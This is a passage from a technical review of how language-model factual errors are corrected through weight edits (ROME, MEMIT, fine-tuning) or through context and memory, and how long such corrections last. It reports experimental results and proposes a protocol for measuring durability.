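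### How ROME and MEMIT change one fact

Knowledge editing tries to avoid this damage by calculating a small change to the weights that corrects one fact. The standard example is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. A developer might use it on a model that still names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, so that it names Jakub Pachocki instead.

1. **Locate the layer.** The researchers run a prompt such as "The chief scientist of OpenAI is" and record the model's internal activity. They run it again with the activity for "OpenAI" scrambled, so that the model loses the answer, and restore the original activity at one layer and word at a time. The places where this brings the answer back matter most for recall. They tend to lie in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name.
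2. **Treat the layer as a store.** Part of each layer multiplies a list of numbers *k*, the key, by a matrix of weights *W* to produce another list *v*, the value. The key roughly identifies the subject, and the value carries what the layer retrieves about it, so *v* = *Wk*.
3. **Find the key and the new value.** ROME averages the key for "OpenAI" over several contexts to get *k*\*. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the rest of the model answer "Jakub Pachocki", while keeping the model's general description of OpenAI similar.
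4. **Solve for the weight change.** ROME replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C* summarizes how often keys from ordinary text point in each direction. When the new weights meet the key *k*\*, the fraction on the right becomes 1, so the output is exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output moves by a share of the same change:

share = (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

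The method uses *C* to protect heavily used directions by pushing the side effects into rarely used ones. For example, suppose each key has two numbers, *k*\* = (1, 1), and ordinary text uses the first direction four times as heavily as the second, so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then *C*⁻¹*k*\* = (0.25, 1). A key of (1, 0) receives 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the change, and a key of (0, 1) receives 80%. Each would receive 50% if the method ignored *C*.

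MEMIT, from 2023, edits many facts at once. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix *K* and the missing parts of their values, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, in a matrix *R*, and adds to the weights

*RK*ᵀ(*C*₀ + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

where *C*₀ is a version of *C* scaled to set how strongly the old facts resist change. This is a compromise between old and new facts, so each new value is only approximately right. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, each of which closes part of the gap.

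Kaplan and colleagues use a similar picture of keys and values to explain the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. In their account, teaching a model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to how much the two places' keys overlap.

Editing does not fully avoid such damage. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and then tested it on 100 unrelated facts it had known before. It got only about 80% of them right, and the editing method made little difference.

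### Edits tested on real errors

Early tests of editing rarely checked whether the model had been wrong in the first place. Llama2-7B, for example, already got 47% of one popular test set right before any editing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, therefore collected questions that each of three small models answered wrongly, and edited about 2,000 errors per model. They measured five things, shown here for methods that change the weights:

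| Measure | Example after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?" | About 60% right on two models with one form of fine-tuning; MEMIT, ROME and adapters generally did better, in that order |
| Generalization | The same fact rephrased, reversed, or as a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question | Slightly better or worse than with no edit |
| Portability | "Where was the Chief Scientist of OpenAI born?" | Mostly worse than with no edit |
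| Locality | "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", which should keep its old answer | On two models, under 40% of answers unchanged with most methods |
| Robustness | The user objects to the corrected answer up to ten times | Steady for ROME and MEMIT on two models; a sharp drop on the third |

The fine-tuning method with about 60% efficacy had scored almost 100% on the older test sets. It also had the best locality, leaving about 80% of other answers unchanged on one model. Huang and colleagues found no clear relation between efficacy and locality, so a successful correction does not mean that the rest of the model is intact.

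Efficacy is also a poor predictor of generalization. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate table and leaves the original weights unchanged, had the highest efficacy of all but did worse than the unedited model on rephrased and reversed questions. A developer who checks a correction only by repeating the flagged question could easily miss this failure. Supplying the fact in the prompt also had higher efficacy than every method that changed the weights.

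The locality figures probably overstate the harm somewhat, because they count every changed answer, including wrong answers that became right, and because the questions concern the edited subject, where side effects should be largest. Even so, a method that changes most of a model's other answers about OpenAI is poorly suited to updating a single fact such as a job title.

These tests use short questions, except for the robustness test, which continues the conversation. They therefore don't show whether an edit holds when the model mentions the fact partway through a long answer, such as a legal memo.

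### Facts that follow from the corrected one

A person who accepted the correction that OpenAI's chief scientist is Jakub Pachocki would also change their answer about where the chief scientist was born, from Russia to Poland. The edited models often did not revise both answers. On questions that required two to six such inferences, most methods that change the weights did worse than no editing.

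Part of the explanation is that a model may never work out the second answer from the first. Huang and colleagues found that unedited models answered some multi-step questions correctly despite getting the first step wrong. They suggest that these models had memorized the final answers separately. If so, correcting the chief scientist's name would not change a memorized birthplace.

Even a model that combines facts may do so too late to produce the right answer. Cheang and colleagues describe recall as a sequence in which early layers build up information about the subject, middle layers pass it to the end of the question, and later layers extract the answer. To answer without writing any intermediate steps, the model would have to retrieve the name "Pachocki" and then look up his birthplace in one pass through its layers. An edit that takes effect in the middle layers may leave too few layers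 for the second lookup. Letting the model write the name first could help, but none of these editing experiments tested that.

Reversed questions cause a related problem. ROME ties the correction to the key for "OpenAI", but "Where is Jakub Pachocki chief scientist?" produces a key for Pachocki. Unedited models have similar trouble with facts they learned in pre-training. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it stored when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, most of the models they tested did no worse on reversed questions, so the link often exists but is difficult to recall.

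An edit must also leave some closely related answers unchanged. It should change the birthplace but not the name of OpenAI's CEO, and ROME's calculation doesn't distinguish between the two. A developer could add the implied facts to the training set one by one, but their number grows quickly, and each has its own side effects.

### Shorter answers and weaker general skills

Training on facts can also change how a model writes. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three assistant models, each with about 3 to 4 billion weights, on two sets of questions and answers totaling 9,600. One set came from technical documents on energy and engineering, and the other from biomedical articles published after the models' release. One pass through a set raised accuracy on reworded questions about its facts by only about 15 percentage points on average.

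The losses on other tests were much larger. SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on the biomedical questions rose by 21 points after training, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 71% to 9%. Across all models and subjects, scores on four benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and programming fell by an average of 35 points. Scores on a fifth, MMLU, which the researchers measured by comparing the probabilities of multiple-choice options, hardly changed. The models seem to have kept much of their knowledge but stopped using it as an assistant would.

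The training answers were around 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long, compared with about 340 for the models' usual answers to general instructions. After training, the median response on IFEval fell from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, a trained model wrote a single sentence that contained a capital letter.

Shi and colleagues prevented most of this by having the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training. While the model learned the new facts, they also penalized it for departing from its original word probabilities on those saved answers:

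total loss = loss on the new facts + 0.25 × divergence from the original model

The average decline on the five benchmarks fell from 28.1 to 2.4 points, and the model learned the new facts just as well. To find out why, they varied the extra text and how the model learned from it:

| Extra text used in training | Average decline, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1 |
| None, but with the penalty applied to the answers about new facts | 20.6 |
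| Text the model wrote without any instruction | 9.2 |
| General instructions with answers from a public dataset | 7.5 |
| The same instructions with the model's own answers, learned as ordinary examples | 3.1 |
| The same instructions and the model's own answers, with the penalty | 2.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the model's own answers to ordinary instructions, and the exact form of the loss mattered little. This fits the earlier finding that preference training works better on the model's own text. Having the model rewrite each correction in its own words helped less, limiting the decline to 11.5 points, and the model learned slightly fewer facts.

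InstructReplay does not show that the model retains old facts, because none of its five benchmarks tests whether the model still answers factual questions it could answer before. MMLU scores also fell slightly more with replay (1.3 points) than without it (0.4). Kaplan and colleagues did test old facts, and a similar penalty preserved them when applied to short factual questions. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a penalty on short factual answers did little to protect general skills. The penalty seems to protect mainly the kind of text it is applied to, so a developer may need to replay both known facts and ordinary conversations. The replay experiments lasted only 300 training steps, and larger models may respond differently.

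### Invented facts and real deployment errors

When researchers invent a city such as Bergadena, they know the model has not read about it, and they can change its overlap with real cities by changing only its name. Such experiments can show that one cause of forgetting exists. They are less useful for predicting how much a real batch of corrections will damage a model, because real corrections mix familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

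Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because, they argue, most new facts a model meets are about subjects it already knows. Pairing a real subject with a false answer does not solve the problem, because the model may already know the true answer. The experiment would then measure how the model replaces an old fact rather than how it learns a new one.

CounterFact, a widely used editing dataset, consists of edits that replace a true fact with a false one. Wen and Zhang, for example, edited GPT-2 XL to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. They chose only facts that the model had originally learned well, so their results show that an edit can override confident knowledge. But a correction made in deployment replaces a falsehood with a truth, and other facts in the model may already support that truth. A model that has not learned that Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist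 may still have learned where he was born, whereas nothing else in its training text fits with Apple having developed Windows Mobile. Experiments with counterfactual edits may therefore underestimate how well true corrections spread to related facts.

The benchmark of real hallucinations is closer to deployment conditions, but it covers only questions with a single answer in Wikidata, which excludes *Ostrander*, an invented case with no true answer. An edit could attach "does not exist" to the case's name, but the lawyer asks about lost luggage without naming the case, so the edit would take effect only once the assistant had begun to cite it.

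## Tests of how long corrections in the weights last

The experiments described so far mostly tested corrections right after training, which does not show whether they last. Suppose the assistant has learned that *Ostrander v. Kestrel Ferries* does not exist. The correction is durable if it passes three tests:

- It survives unrelated fine-tuning, such as training the assistant to write better code.
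- It survives further corrections, such as training on a hundred other invented cases.
- It holds when the lawyer words the question differently or the model reasons at length before answering.

For the first two tests, the basic measure is

retention = corrections that worked at first and still work ÷ corrections that worked at first

The overall success rate is a poor measure of how long corrections last because later training can also make failed corrections start working. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, made 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated reasoning questions. The success rate rose from 78% to 81%. They suggest that fine-tuning removed some edits that had been blocking others.

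### Unrelated fine-tuning

Wen and Zhang edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned well, then trained the model on one of four kinds of material: web text, short factual statements, film reviews to label as positive or negative, or instructions with answers. They removed any text that shared a key word with the edited facts, so the new material did not contradict the edits. For comparison, they tracked 100 facts the model had learned in pre-training.

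Every edit worked at first, but the model generally lost edited facts far more readily than original ones. Llama3-8B showed a similar pattern after training on up to 100,000 instructions with answers:

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Original facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 83% |
| MALMEN | 82% | 82% |

MALMEN trains a second network to calculate the change to the weights. Its edits lost 18 points during later fine-tuning, whereas nearly all of the original facts' losses came from the editing itself. The edits are therefore less durable than the original facts, although they look equally durable when the losses from editing are included.

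The probability a model gives to an edited answer poorly predicts how long the edit will last. After ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple, GPT-2 XL gave "Apple" a probability of 99%, although it had originally given "Microsoft" only 26%. After less than half a pass of training on the web text, the probability of "Apple" fell to 30%. After two passes, the most likely answers were "Intel", "Nokia" and "Google", and "Microsoft" was still not among them. In most lost edits, a related word similarly replaced the edited answer. A correction that fades may therefore produce a new error, which a developer who checks only for the old one would miss.

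Cheng and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. On one set of facts, full fine-tuning cut the success rate of edits by an average of 38%, and training a small adapter cut it by about 29%. Full fine-tuning cut the rate by about 5% in GPT-J, an older model, but by 74% in Llama2.

Edits made with AlphaEdit faded more than those made with MEMIT. In Llama2, an adapter cut the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from 93% to 50%. AlphaEdit protects a model's existing facts by confining each edit to directions in the weights that those facts do not use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this also makes the edits easier to overwrite, because later training can disturb those directions without raising its own loss.

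Freezing the edited layers during later training may help corrections last. When Wen and Zhang trained only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the model kept edited facts as well as it kept original ones. But a model with frozen layers learns new material more slowly, and a developer who makes many edits will eventually run out of layers to train.

Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama2. After 100 edits, fine-tuning every layer left 98% of the edits working, but fine-tuning just the unedited layers left only 72%. The 98% is doubtful because the paper's main results give that figure for GPT-2 XL, and between 48% and 66% for Llama2. If the Llama2 figures are the right comparison, freezing the edited layers helped in this experiment too.

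### Further corrections

Developers find new errors all the time, so each correction also has to survive the ones that follow. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, a small open model, one after another. For each fact they trained an adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. One fact was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested each fact with five kinds of question that the training had not included:

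| Kind | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does zorvathine change phase? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone make solid zorvathine liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a zorvathine vessel hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does it react to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts |

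Strict grading requires an answer to the question asked. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that only states the fact. For the vessel question, "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes under lenient grading but fails under strict grading. Under lenient grading, the untrained model scored 4%, and the same model with the fact in its prompt scored 91%.

Some models were trained on a single sentence per fact, repeated in two formats. Others were trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with ordinary knowledge. Right after training on a fact, lenient scores exceeded strict ones by 26–28 points with the repeated sentence and by only 3–4 points with varied examples. Models trained on the repeated sentence could often recite a fact they could not use. Training them for eight times as many steps did not consistently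 help.

After training on all twenty facts, O'Neill and colleagues retested the first nineteen with strict grading, leaving out the counterfactual questions. Accuracy was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, it was 3% and 37%, respectively.

They also tried distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model reads the fact in its prompt and the model in training learns to match the copy's word probabilities without seeing the fact. In the off-policy version, the copy writes the practice answers once, in advance, while in the on-policy version the model in training writes new ones at every step. Accuracy on the earlier facts was 13% off-policy and 27–31% on-policy.

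To find out whether retention depended on the training of the earlier fact or of the later ones, O'Neill and colleagues varied the two separately. They wrote one fact, followed by ten others, and repeated this for 24 different starting facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the starting fact:

| | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting fact from repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
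| Starting fact from varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training with varied examples of the later facts raised retention by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 29 to 46). Training with varied examples of the starting fact lowered it by 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. Whether a correction lasts therefore depends mostly on how the next corrections are trained, so a developer cannot make it last just by training it carefully.

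This result also weakens Wen and Zhang's suggestion that original facts last because they appeared in training in many different phrasings. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, varied phrasing made a fact easier to use but did not make it last longer. However, pre-training includes far more than 24 examples of many facts, so the explanation may still hold at that scale.

Varied examples may have worked better partly because they changed the weights less. Repeated statements moved the weights further in the same number of steps, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on 100 unrelated test items fell from 81% to 62% over the twenty facts. That is a large loss for twenty corrections, though training on many corrections in one batch might lower the score less per fact.

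Long runs of edits cause similar damage. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), AlphaEdit's average score on a small reasoning model fell from 35 for single edits to 24 for sequential edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that 1,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits reduced Qwen2.5-7B to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It also reports that sequential editing changes how much a model relies on a supplied document versus its own memory, even for unedited facts.

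*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) had more success by training the model on stories that explain each new fact and on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Over five batches of edits, performance on the earlier batches declined only modestly, and MMLU scores did not fall. Like O'Neill and colleagues' varied examples, this method gives the model more to learn from than a bare statement of the fact.

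### Erased or out of reach

A model that stops stating a fact may have lost it, or may still store it but fail to produce it. A developer would have to teach a lost fact again, but brief retraining or a better prompt might be enough to recover one the model still stores.

To distinguish these cases, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to one standard sentence stating each fact. They measured

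share of gain kept = (log-probability now − log-probability before training) ÷ (log-probability just after training − log-probability before training)

For example, if training on a fact raises its sentence's score from −40 to −10 and later training lowers it to −19.3, the model has kept 20.7 points of the 30-point gain, or 69%.

In 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact after the twentieth. It still kept a median of 69% of the gain in these cases. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained something from a fact written later. The model seems to have kept a trace of the older fact while newer ones replaced it in the answers.

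In another experiment, they froze each adapter after training and left it active instead of merging it, so no later step overwrote the weights that carried an earlier fact. Accuracy on application and composition questions about earlier facts was 44%, no better than with merging. Adding a penalty that made each new adapter act on different directions from the old ones raised accuracy only to 47%. Later updates can apparently interfere with earlier ones without changing them.

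This evidence for lost access is indirect, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. They tracked one sentence per fact and did not show that the model could recover the answers. Later training on similar sentences might also keep an old sentence probable after the model has lost the fact it states. General damage to the model could explain some failures, but probably not most, because after learning twenty facts from varied examples, the model answered 77% of the application and composition questions correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt.

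An edit may also hide a falsehood without erasing it. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ali Holmov and others, in which masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of a set of ROME and MEMIT edits. Ordinary fine-tuning seems less likely to restore the old answer, since Wen and Zhang's models usually switched to a different one.

### Rewording and reasoning

A correction can fail under new wording even without further training. Huang and colleagues' edited models, for instance, did about as well on rephrased questions as models with no edit. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests that this happens because editing methods search for the smallest change that produces the desired answer, much as an attacker searches for the smallest change to an image that fools a classifier. Such a change may exploit a shortcut in the network without altering the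 information the model stores about the subject.

Reasoning gives a corrected error more chances to return. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* found that an edited reasoning model could produce the right next word, but that its own reasoning often led it back to the outdated fact. An assistant asked directly might likewise say that the case *Ostrander* does not exist, then rely on it halfway through a legal memo.

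### Why training on a model's own text may cause less forgetting

An earlier correction is part of what the model already knows by the next update, so methods that preserve old knowledge may preserve corrections too. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They ran dozens of versions with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on older tests almost unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning lowered them.

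They explain this by how far training moves the model's answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(*y*) × log( new(*y*) / old(*y*) )

The sum runs over all possible answers *y*. Suppose a model is asked for any even number and answers 4 50% of the time, 8 29% of the time, 6 1% of the time, and 7, which is wrong, 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy by removing the 7 and scaling up the other answers in proportion, which gives a divergence of log(1/0.8) = 0.22. Supervised fine-tuning on examples where the answer is always 6 also reaches perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.6.

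The best predictor of forgetting was the same divergence with the old and new models swapped, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a tiny image classifier and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on supervised examples chosen to minimize this divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting may therefore depend more on the outputs a model is trained to produce than on the training algorithm.

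*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions and measured its average accuracy on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised the MMLU score by 11 points but lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, raised the MMLU score by about 15 points without lowering that average.

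The source of the training text explained the difference. The penalty that holds a model near its starting point did not, since GRPO usually caused just as little forgetting without it. Supervised training on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but having the model write new answers before each pass through the data removed most of it. A developer could do this at much lower cost than full reinforcement learning.

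Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, dispute that the source of the training text is the deciding factor. They trained small student models to match a larger teacher, using text generated by either the student or the teacher, and separately varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a low learning rate, average scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model had generated the text.

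Part of the advantage that others attribute to on-policy training may therefore come from gentler updates. When Chen, Razin and colleagues lowered the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot less but also learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data. Piskorz and colleagues' student models, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, avoided this trade-off with one form of the training objective, perhaps because a teacher's full word probabilities contain more information than a single example answer.

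O'Neill and colleagues' distillation results are the most relevant here because they measure taught facts instead of general skills. On-policy text roughly doubled retention, but varied supervised examples improved it more. The team used the same learning rate for these methods, so the advantage of on-policy text might be smaller with a lower learning rate.

Reinforcement learning cannot supply a fact that the model lacks, but distillation can, because the teacher reads the fact in its prompt.

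### Replay and adapters

A developer can also mix old material into new training. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) had models generate text before fine-tuning, then penalized them for changing their predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting and allowed fast training at a high learning rate. The method failed for models with little spare capacity, because they could store new information only by overwriting old knowledge.

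Replaying text that the model generated itself may not preserve a rare correction, because the model is unlikely to mention *Ostrander* unprompted. Adding past corrections to the replayed text would be a simple remedy. Shi and colleagues did not test whether InstructReplay preserves earlier corrections.

Adapters forget less than full fine-tuning partly because they learn less. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, adapters raised accuracy on new facts by 5 points, a third of the gain from full fine-tuning, and lowered scores on general tests by 14 points, about half the drop from full fine-tuning. Adapters therefore lost more on general tests for each point they gained on new facts.

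### Does a habit of admitting ignorance last?

If training on detected errors mainly teaches a model to say "I don't know", that behavior has to last too. Few published experiments test this directly by training a model to abstain, fine-tuning it on unrelated data, and measuring its false answers again. The closest evidence suggests that the behavior is easily lost.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested Tülu, an open model with published versions from each stage of post-training. On questions that lacked necessary information, the model became much less likely to abstain during supervised fine-tuning. Abstention also declined after the final stage, in which reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and compliance with instructions. The stages ran in sequence in a single recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate which part of the training caused the decline.

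*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on HotpotQA, a set of answerable questions, made it much less likely to say when it did not know an answer. A few steps of training on honest answers restored this behavior. Probes built on the original model could still separate questions the fine-tuned model could answer from those it could not. The fine-tuned model apparently retained this information but no longer used it when responding. Developers might therefore be able to restore abstention with little training after each update, if they test for its loss.

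### A protocol for measuring durability

No single experiment described here covers all three tests of durability, but a developer could combine their methods as follows.

1. Collect at least 300 detected errors and note whether each calls for a new fact, the replacement of a false one, better recall or an admission of ignorance. With 300 corrections, a retention of 70% has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 50, as in Wen and Zhang's experiment, the margin is about 13.
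2. Choose 300 similar questions that the model already answers correctly. Also keep a copy of the model without the corrections and give it all the same later training, to show which errors would have disappeared anyway.
3. Correct the errors and test at once, using all five kinds of question, with and without reasoning, and in long answers as well as short ones. Retest the 300 original facts too, so that damage from the correction itself does not count as later forgetting.
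4. Train separate copies of the corrected model on unrelated material and on further batches of corrections. Use at least two learning rates, and remove any text that mentions the corrected facts.
5. Test after every batch. Wen and Zhang's edits faded quickly and then leveled off, which a single test at the end would not reveal.
6. Calculate retention for the corrections and for the original facts, both measured from step 3. If the model keeps 95% of the original facts and 70% of the corrections, the corrections have an excess loss of 25 points.
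7. Sort the failures into returns of the old error, new errors and unnecessary refusals. For corrections that teach abstention, include answerable questions to detect excessive caution.
8. Retrain the model briefly on half of the lost corrections and test the other half. If those also return, the model had probably lost access to them. If they do not, the developer will have to teach them again, as with any correction when a newly pre-trained model replaces the old one.

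## Comparisons of corrections in the weights with corrections in the context

A correction in the weights can fade under later training, and the developer has to teach it again to each new model. A correction in the context is ordinary text, so it has neither problem, but it works only when the model reads and follows it. Several research groups have given models the same information both ways and compared the results.

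### Three forms of in-context correction

The simplest correction in the context is a remark within a conversation. When the lawyer replies that *Ostrander v. Kestrel Ferries* does not exist, the assistant reads that reply, along with everything before it, each time it writes another message. The reply makes the assistant less likely to cite the case again.

A program can also supply the remark. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that splits an answer into claims, retrieves evidence for and against each, and estimates the probability that each is true. It then gives a model the doubtful claims, along with the passages that contradict the false ones, and prompts it to rewrite the answer. The program repeats these steps until the share of supported claims reaches a set level or stops rising. In *Features as Rewards*, similar repairs placed in the running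 text accounted for most of the fall in hallucinations.

The second form is a retrieved document. The developer stores each passage with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the lawyer asks about lost luggage, the system computes an embedding for the question, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the prompt.

The third is a lesson stored in external memory. After the conversation, a model writes a short note, such as "*Ostrander* does not exist; search the legal database before citing a luggage case". The system retrieves the note when a similar question comes up, possibly from another user.

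Researchers who compare these methods with weight edits call them in-context editing. Some versions add examples that show the model how to follow a new fact, but *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) proposes a method that does not need examples for each fact. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) calls the change temporary because it lasts only while the text is in the prompt.

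### The same facts given both ways

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, some of them about fictional celebrities such as the director of a made-up film. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, the model almost never chose the right name when given only the description. It tended to choose names it had been trained to produce as answers. With the whole dataset in its prompt and no fine-tuning, it chose correctly nearly every time.

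Putting the facts in the context also worked better than fine-tuning for simple deductions, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp." The advantage was smaller with a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories, where the fine-tuned model could answer some reversed questions, perhaps because other facts in the set pointed to the same answer. The context helped very little when the data contained only one fact about a category.

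Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the dataset and write rephrasings, reversals and inferences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set did about as well as putting the dataset in the context on the celebrity questions, and sometimes better on other tests. The weights can therefore support these inferences if the training data states them explicitly. O'Neill and colleagues' varied examples worked in a similar way, although the untrained model with the fact in its prompt still scored high, at 91% under lenient grading.

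How well a model answers questions about a fact it was trained on depends heavily on the format of the question. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 facts written as plain questions and answers. On reworded questions in the same layout, the trained model got 78% right, compared with 53% for the original model with the fact in its prompt. In the ordinary chat format, the trained model got only 30% right, while the original model, again given the fact, got 80%. An assistant's users write in the chat format, so a developer who tested only the training layout would wrongly conclude that training works better for them than putting the fact in the prompt.

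This training also made the model worse at school arithmetic. After Saka trained a smaller Qwen model on 30 facts in sequence, its score fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. About 24 of the 38 points lost came from answers that left out the required marker before the result, and the other 14 came from worse reasoning. With a lower learning rate, the model stored fewer than half as many facts, and its score still fell by 36 points. InstructReplay's results suggest that replaying ordinary conversations could prevent much of this loss, but Saka did not test replay.

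*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* compares weight edits with SCR, a method that stores the new facts as text and retrieves the relevant ones. The table gives a small reasoning model's accuracy after a single edit and after a sequence of edits.

| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Question that uses the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3% | 3% | 4% |
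| ROME (weights) | 36% → 1% | 42% → 0% | 18% → 0% |
| AlphaEdit (weights) | 43% → 46% | 24% → 35% | 9% → 8% |
| SCR (context) | 85% → 90% | 84% → 90% | 42% → 45% |

SCR did much better than the other methods on every measure, and its scores didn't fall as corrections accumulated. But even with SCR, the model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions in the last column, which involve other names for the subject, reversed relations and consequences of the fact, so giving the model a correct note doesn't guarantee that it will reason correctly from it.

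The gap is smaller when developers use better training methods. Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, gave Qwen3-8B whole documents, including patient records, research papers and company reports, either by putting the right document in the prompt or by training the model on answers it had written with that document in the prompt. Average scores over five sets of questions were 25 without the document, 74 with it in the prompt, 64.5 with a trained adapter and 60 after full fine-tuning. The adapter produced about four-fifths of the gain from the prompt. It did worst on calculations from company reports, where it scored 49 against 67 for the prompt.

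Weight changes can also appear to match examples in the context when the test is narrow. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite parts of a small Qwen model's weights so that it could do simple word tasks, such as naming a country's capital. In the runs that Claude finished, the edited model scored 88.5%, compared with 89.3% for the original model with 16 examples in its prompt. When the researchers changed the wording of the questions, the edited model's score fell to 13%, while the prompted model still scored 89%. In another set of runs, they told Claude that four wordings would count. Average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell somewhat.

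Most of these comparisons favor the context because the researchers put the right text in the prompt, whereas a released assistant has to find it. In Saka's chat-format test, the model answered 80% of questions correctly with the fact in the prompt and 30% with the fact in the weights. Even if the model answered wrongly every time retrieval missed the right note, notes would still do better as long as retrieval found it for more than about 38% (0.30/0.80) of the relevant questions.

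### Learning from feedback with frozen weights

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether feedback stored as text can improve an assistant over repeated tasks. They work for the company that makes Spark, the memory system they tested. Mistral Large played a bank's customer service agent in 97 tasks, each a conversation with a customer simulated by another model. A task succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the right state.

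The agent could search about 700 policy documents in every condition. In the baseline, it kept nothing between attempts. In the "experience" condition, it learned only whether each conversation had succeeded, then wrote a lesson for the memory store. After a failure, it could record only what to avoid, so that it would not store an unverified guess. In the "instruction" condition, after a failure, the agent also saw the correct sequence of actions and turned it into a rule of the form "when the customer does this, do that".

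The agent attempted every task four times, and it attempted all 97 once before starting the second round.

| | No memory | Verdicts only | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Tasks solved in the first round | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Tasks solved in the fourth round | no clear change | 14 | 23 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |

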